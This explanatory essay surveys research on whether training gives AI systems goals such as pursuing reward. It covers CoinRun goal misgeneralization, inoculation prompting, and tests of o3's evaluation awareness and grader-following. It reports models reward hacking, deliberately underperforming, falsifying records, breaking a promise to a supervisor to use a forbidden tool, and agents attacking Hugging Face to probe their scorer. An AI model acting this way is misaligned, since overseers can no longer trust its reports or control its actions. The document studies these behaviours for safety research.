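| Anna | Takes the 8.10 | Stays at home | Takes the 8.10 | Takes a bus to work |
| Ben | Takes the 8.10 | Takes the 8.10 | Takes the 8.40 | Phones his friend |
| Carl | Takes the 8.10 | Takes the 8.10 | Takes the 8.10 | Walks to the station and back |

A useful test puts an AI system in a situation where the training objective and another possible goal would lead to different actions. To tell a goal from a habit, researchers can also block the system's usual route and see whether it finds another.

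But the system has to know about the change. If nobody told Anna that her office is closed, she will take the 8.10, and we might wrongly conclude that she doesn't care about work.

Collecting more data from training can't replace such a test. Developers often use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, for example by running tests on code. The program can make mistakes, and a wrong answer that passes the check gets the same reward as a right one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that the training record alone can't show which rewarded answers were right, even if it includes every answer, reward and change to the model. If so, the record is also unlikely to show whether the model was trying to do the task.

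### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known test of this kind uses CoinRun, a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to run through levels full of enemies and obstacles. It got a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, dodging enemies as well as before.

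An agent can hit the coin by accident on its way past, so success rates in this game are easy to misread. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the trained agent got the moved coin in 59 per cent of levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent didn't turn aside for the coin, and the small difference could come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than from partly wanting the coin.

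This result is evidence against the agent having a goal of getting coins. It is also some evidence against a goal of getting reward, because the coin was the only source of reward. But the agent chose its actions from the picture on the screen and had probably never represented reward, so we can learn little from it about a system that understands how its developers reward it.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent's goal was to reach the end of the level by letting it run through the end wall. It kept going right in all 114 cases where it got that far. This was surprising because the agent learned using both an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which is its value function. The critic gave its highest values to situations just before the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to its estimates. The actor ran past this point, so anyone who inferred the agent's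 goal from its value function would have predicted its behaviour wrongly.

The CoinRun agent might represent "go right" as a goal, or it might just have a habit of going right. Langosco and colleagues define *goal misgeneralization* as behaviour that earns little reward but is easier to explain as the pursuit of some goal than as the output of a mechanism without one. They calculated the probability that paths in a small grid came from a goal-directed agent. It was above 99.9 per cent for a path to the goal's former location, and about 7 per cent for a path where the agent got stuck because its starting point had changed. This calculation separates skilled failures from clumsy ones, but it tests only whether an agent behaves as if it were optimising for a goal, not whether anything in its network represents one. A well-trained habit of running right and jumping over things could explain the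 CoinRun result.

In another of their games, the agent used keys to open chests and got a reward only for the chests. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect them all, although it needed only half. Collecting keys had become something like a goal in itself, as the signal had for the rats that pressed a lever for it after the sugar water had lost its appeal.

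These failures were fairly easy to prevent. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, agents became much better at going for it. Shah and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could also find coins elsewhere. This fits Christiano's argument that training favours the training objective over its substitutes wherever they would lead to different actions. But getting the coin still earned the reward in every level, so the improved agents might have been pursuing either the coin or the reward.

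### When cheating spreads

Unlike the CoinRun agent, a language model can represent rewards, tests and cheating from the start. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that learning to reward hack can also lead a model to misbehave in situations unlike its training.

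*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) explains such findings by saying that models come to treat the approval of the *grader*, the automated process that scores them, as a target separate from doing the task. That may be part of the explanation, but a wish for approval doesn't obviously explain misbehaviour that no grader would reward, and a narrow habit of cheating on tests shouldn't affect answers about other subjects. The models may instead have learned a broader trait that went along with the rewarded answers, such as being the kind of assistant that cheats, like a child who is praised for bullying and becomes a bully.

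In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI report running some of the same tests on an unreleased version of o3, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. This version had been trained with reinforcement learning to improve its abilities, but had no safety training. They found no misbehaviour of the kind Anthropic had tested for. This doesn't conflict with Anthropic's findings, because successful cheating stayed very rare in that part of o3's training, and the wider misbehaviour may appear only if training has rewarded a lot of cheating.

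### Changing the instruction during training

If a model learns what sort of assistant to be from the answers that training strengthens, it should learn something different from the same answers in a different setting. Two groups tested this in October 2025 using *inoculation prompting*. They added an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then removed the instruction after training.

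In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tested a harmless case, training GPT-4.1 on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then answered other questions in Spanish and in capitals too. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new questions in English, though still often in capitals.

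Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training has less reason to change how the model behaves in general. A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a model has one score for Spanish and one for English, and turns the scores into probabilities. Training on a Spanish example raises the Spanish score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave to Spanish. If the instruction raises p from 0.01 to 0.95, then 1 − p falls from 0.99 to 0.05, and each example raises the score about a twentieth as much.

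They tested this explanation on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, by teaching it that a character called Alice answers in capitals and one called Bob answers in Spanish. Instructions that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after the model had learned the associations.

The technique also worked on broader traits. Earlier research had found that a model trained to write insecure code can start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Tan and colleagues reproduced this with GPT-4.1 by training it on insecure code, examples of reward hacking, or answers that expressed unpopular tastes in art and music. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the malicious answers in all three cases. The models still showed the narrow behaviour from those examples, such as writing insecure code, when the instruction was removed.

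Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this more directly on cheating. They trained another small model, Qwen-2-7B, on programs that all passed the one test the model could see but didn't solve the problem. When the training instructions asked for such programs, the model later cheated less and solved more problems than a model trained on the same programs without that instruction. With two of the four instructions they tried, it did better than before training.

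The wording of a training instruction can greatly affect what a model learns. In an experiment on flattery, Wichers and colleagues trained a model to agree with users who were always right, which also made it agree with users who were wrong. Telling the model during training to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct reduced this side effect, but changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction much less effective.

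Inoculation may also fail to keep the unwanted trait out of the model. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction. The models later gave misaligned answers under several other instructions, some of them harmless. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) warns that the bad behaviour can return when the original phrase, or something close to it, is restored. The inoculation seems to have tied the trait to certain contexts.

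Both October papers used *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, so they don't directly show what rewards do. But they are good evidence that we can't infer a model's goals from the answers its training favoured, because each comparison kept the answers the same and changed only the apparent reason for them. If anything, the results support the view that models learn traits that accompany success, and that the setting affects which traits they learn.

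### Right answers, wrong reasoning

In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn to cheat even when training never rewards cheating. They used GPT-4o-mini and a set of programming problems. Each problem came with several tests, one of which was wrong, so a correct program would fail that test.

Researchers told a model to pass tests even if it had to cheat, and it cheated 28 per cent of the time. They threw away every answer in which it cheated and kept 146 honest ones, along with the reasoning it had written before each. Then they trained the model on these answers without the instruction to cheat. On new problems of the same kind, it cheated more than it had before training. When they left the instruction in place during training, cheating fell.

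In its reasoning for the honest answers, the model mentioned the tests half of the time, stated an intention to pass them 32 per cent of the time and noticed that one was wrong 20 per cent of the time. Azarbal and colleagues think that training reinforced this reasoning along with the correct programs, and that the reasoning later led the model to cheat.

A model that wanted reward should have become more honest, since it had seen only honest answers rewarded. The result fits better with the idea that training strengthens whatever habits of thought happen to come before a good outcome, much as a rewarding evening strengthens whatever the woman in the pizzeria was thinking. One commenter described the cheating as a reflex that didn't help the model get reward.

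GPT-4o also cheated more after training on these examples, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot before it, cheated less. The honest endings apparently influenced those two models more than the reasoning about tests did. All the models still cheated more than they did after the same training with the instruction left in.

Training on written reasoning makes a model more likely to write similar reasoning, but it doesn't follow that training also strengthens the hidden computation that first produced that reasoning. Turner had to correct his own essay on this point. Another commenter pointed out that the experiment supports the first claim better than the second. Training on the programs without the reasoning would help to separate the two claims, and Azarbal and colleagues agreed that this would be valuable. They also say that their set-up is almost certainly not why today's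 leading models cheat.

### Do models think about their graders?

In that experiment, an instruction had prompted the model to think about tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that o3 came to do something similar without such an instruction. They use the term *metagaming* for reasoning about scoring or supervision outside a task's scenario, such as wondering whether hidden tests will check an answer.

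Researchers tracked o3 through part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In tests of whether it would behave well, the share of samples containing a statement that o3 might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although this training included no such tests. No such statements appeared in tests of ability, but other reasoning about scoring became more common in both kinds of test.

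In a task about falsifying records, metagaming increased while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase there. In another test, the researchers told the model that scoring above a certain level would stop OpenAI from releasing it. As training went on, the model reasoned more and more about being evaluated. When they told it that scoring *below* that level would stop its release, they found no significant increase. So the model seems to think about evaluation mainly when doing well would have an unwelcome result.

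Thinking about reward is different from acting for it. One task asked the model to give a safety board a copy of answers it had submitted privately. It considered more and more possibilities for what the task might reward, but it misbehaved about as often at the end of training as at the start. Safety training then had mixed effects:

| Test | Metagaming before → after | Misbehaviour before → after |
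|---|---|---|
| Falsifying records | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Deliberately scoring badly | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | not given |

The model may have improved on falsifying records because it learned to be honest for good reasons, or because it learned not to write about the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell which.

The interpretation of the transcripts is also disputed. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* questions whether the published examples show metagaming. A comment on the forum LessWrong about *Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight* compares turning a model's reasoning into a single story to "reading tea leaves". The model often uses "reward", "grade" and "score" interchangeably, or "training" and "evaluation", which makes it hard to say exactly what it believes.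 But the rise in metagaming over training doesn't depend on any one transcript.

Behaviour outside the laboratory can support the same conclusion. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for the evaluation organisation METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they concluded that the agents' motive was to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked.

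### Changing what a model believes about its grader

If a model acts for the grader's approval, changing its beliefs about what the grader likes should change what it does. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, based a test on this idea. They trained models on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that presented the grader's preference as a fact. They did this instead of telling the models the preference directly because models sometimes recognise such a statement as a test of their loyalties and choose accordingly.

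An early version ran into a problem. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain style of code may infer that users like it too and adopt the style for their sake. Højmark and colleagues therefore made the preferences conflict. They trained one copy of a model to believe that the grader prefers single quotation marks and the company's leaders prefer double ones, and another copy to believe the reverse. If R is how often a copy uses single quotation marks, the gap between the copies is:

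gap = logit R(grader prefers single) − logit R(grader prefers double)

Here logit R means log(R / (1 − R)), which lets researchers compare changes that start from very different rates. The gap is positive if the model follows the grader, negative if it follows the leaders, and zero if it uses single quotation marks out of habit, regardless of what it has read.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. The method mostly identified which was which, except that the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers think its training had not fully overcome its earlier tendency to do so.

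They then tested four saved copies of o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later copies followed the grader more strongly, whether the alternative was users, OpenAI's leaders or an invented EU law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so it is unlikely that the later copies had just become better at acting on what they read.

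In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. Some copies of the model learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leaders wanted honesty, while others learned that the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders wanted the task finished.

| Copy of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in logits |
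|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A model whose only goal was to finish its tasks would have broken its promise in both conditions, and one whose only goal was to follow the leaders would have shown the opposite pattern. A fixed habit is also a poor explanation, because the late copy changed its behaviour when its beliefs changed. We count the same kind of change as a sign of a represented goal when the woman finds the restaurant closed and messages her friends.

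Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen a model's tendency to follow the grader's preferences. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models that learned to cheat on coding tasks. In a simple test of style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, and 86 in the version that cheated. In Kimi K2.5, from another company, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The invented documents never mentioned the methods these models used to cheat, so the models seem to have learned something more general than those methods.

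These are the strongest results here for the view that training can produce models that pursue reward. But they don't establish that any of these models would reliably choose reward without the task over the task without reward, which is Turner's test for a reward optimiser. A model can choose single quotation marks and still do the task. The broken-promise test comes closer, because when the grader rewarded honesty, the late copy usually kept its promise, even though it needed the tool to finish the task. However, Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents also made honesty more prominent in general, which could explain part of this result. In a transcript showing a similar choice, a user asked for an odd number, a note described a grader that rewarded even ones, and a late copy of o3 satisfied the grader instead of the user. Højmark and colleagues chose this example because it was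 clear, so it doesn't show how often models do this.

The method also can't show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding further training that would change it. All the evidence of an increase over training comes from one run of one family of models, before safety training, and mostly from short tasks. These results don't establish that the released o3 has the same goal, or that it has this goal in ordinary conversation.

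### Looking for a goal inside the network

Højmark and colleagues don't rely on written reasoning because a model might pursue a goal without writing about it, or write about a goal that has no effect on its actions. Their method avoids this problem by changing the model's beliefs, but the extra training could change the model in other ways too. *Interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a network, might provide independent evidence.

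In 2026, Anthropic published early results about its models. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of the training episodes sampled, even though the prompts didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, simple classifiers showed that the network represented tasks differently depending on how easy they were to cheat on. When researchers suppressed the network's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training.

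The last result matters most because it shows that the model's representation of its grader helped determine what the model did. A network could have such a representation without using it. The representation might still be a source of information rather than a goal. A grader's tests often contain information about what the user wants, so a model whose only goal was to do what the user wants would also do worse without a representation of the grader.

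Researchers could tell these apart by changing the network's representation of what the grader approves of while leaving its representation of the user's wishes alone. If the model then made new plans to satisfy the grader, even when this left the user's task undone, that would be good evidence that the grader's approval was one of its goals. Researchers would still have to watch the model's behaviour, because the CoinRun agent's critic gave the highest value to a place that the agent ran straight past.
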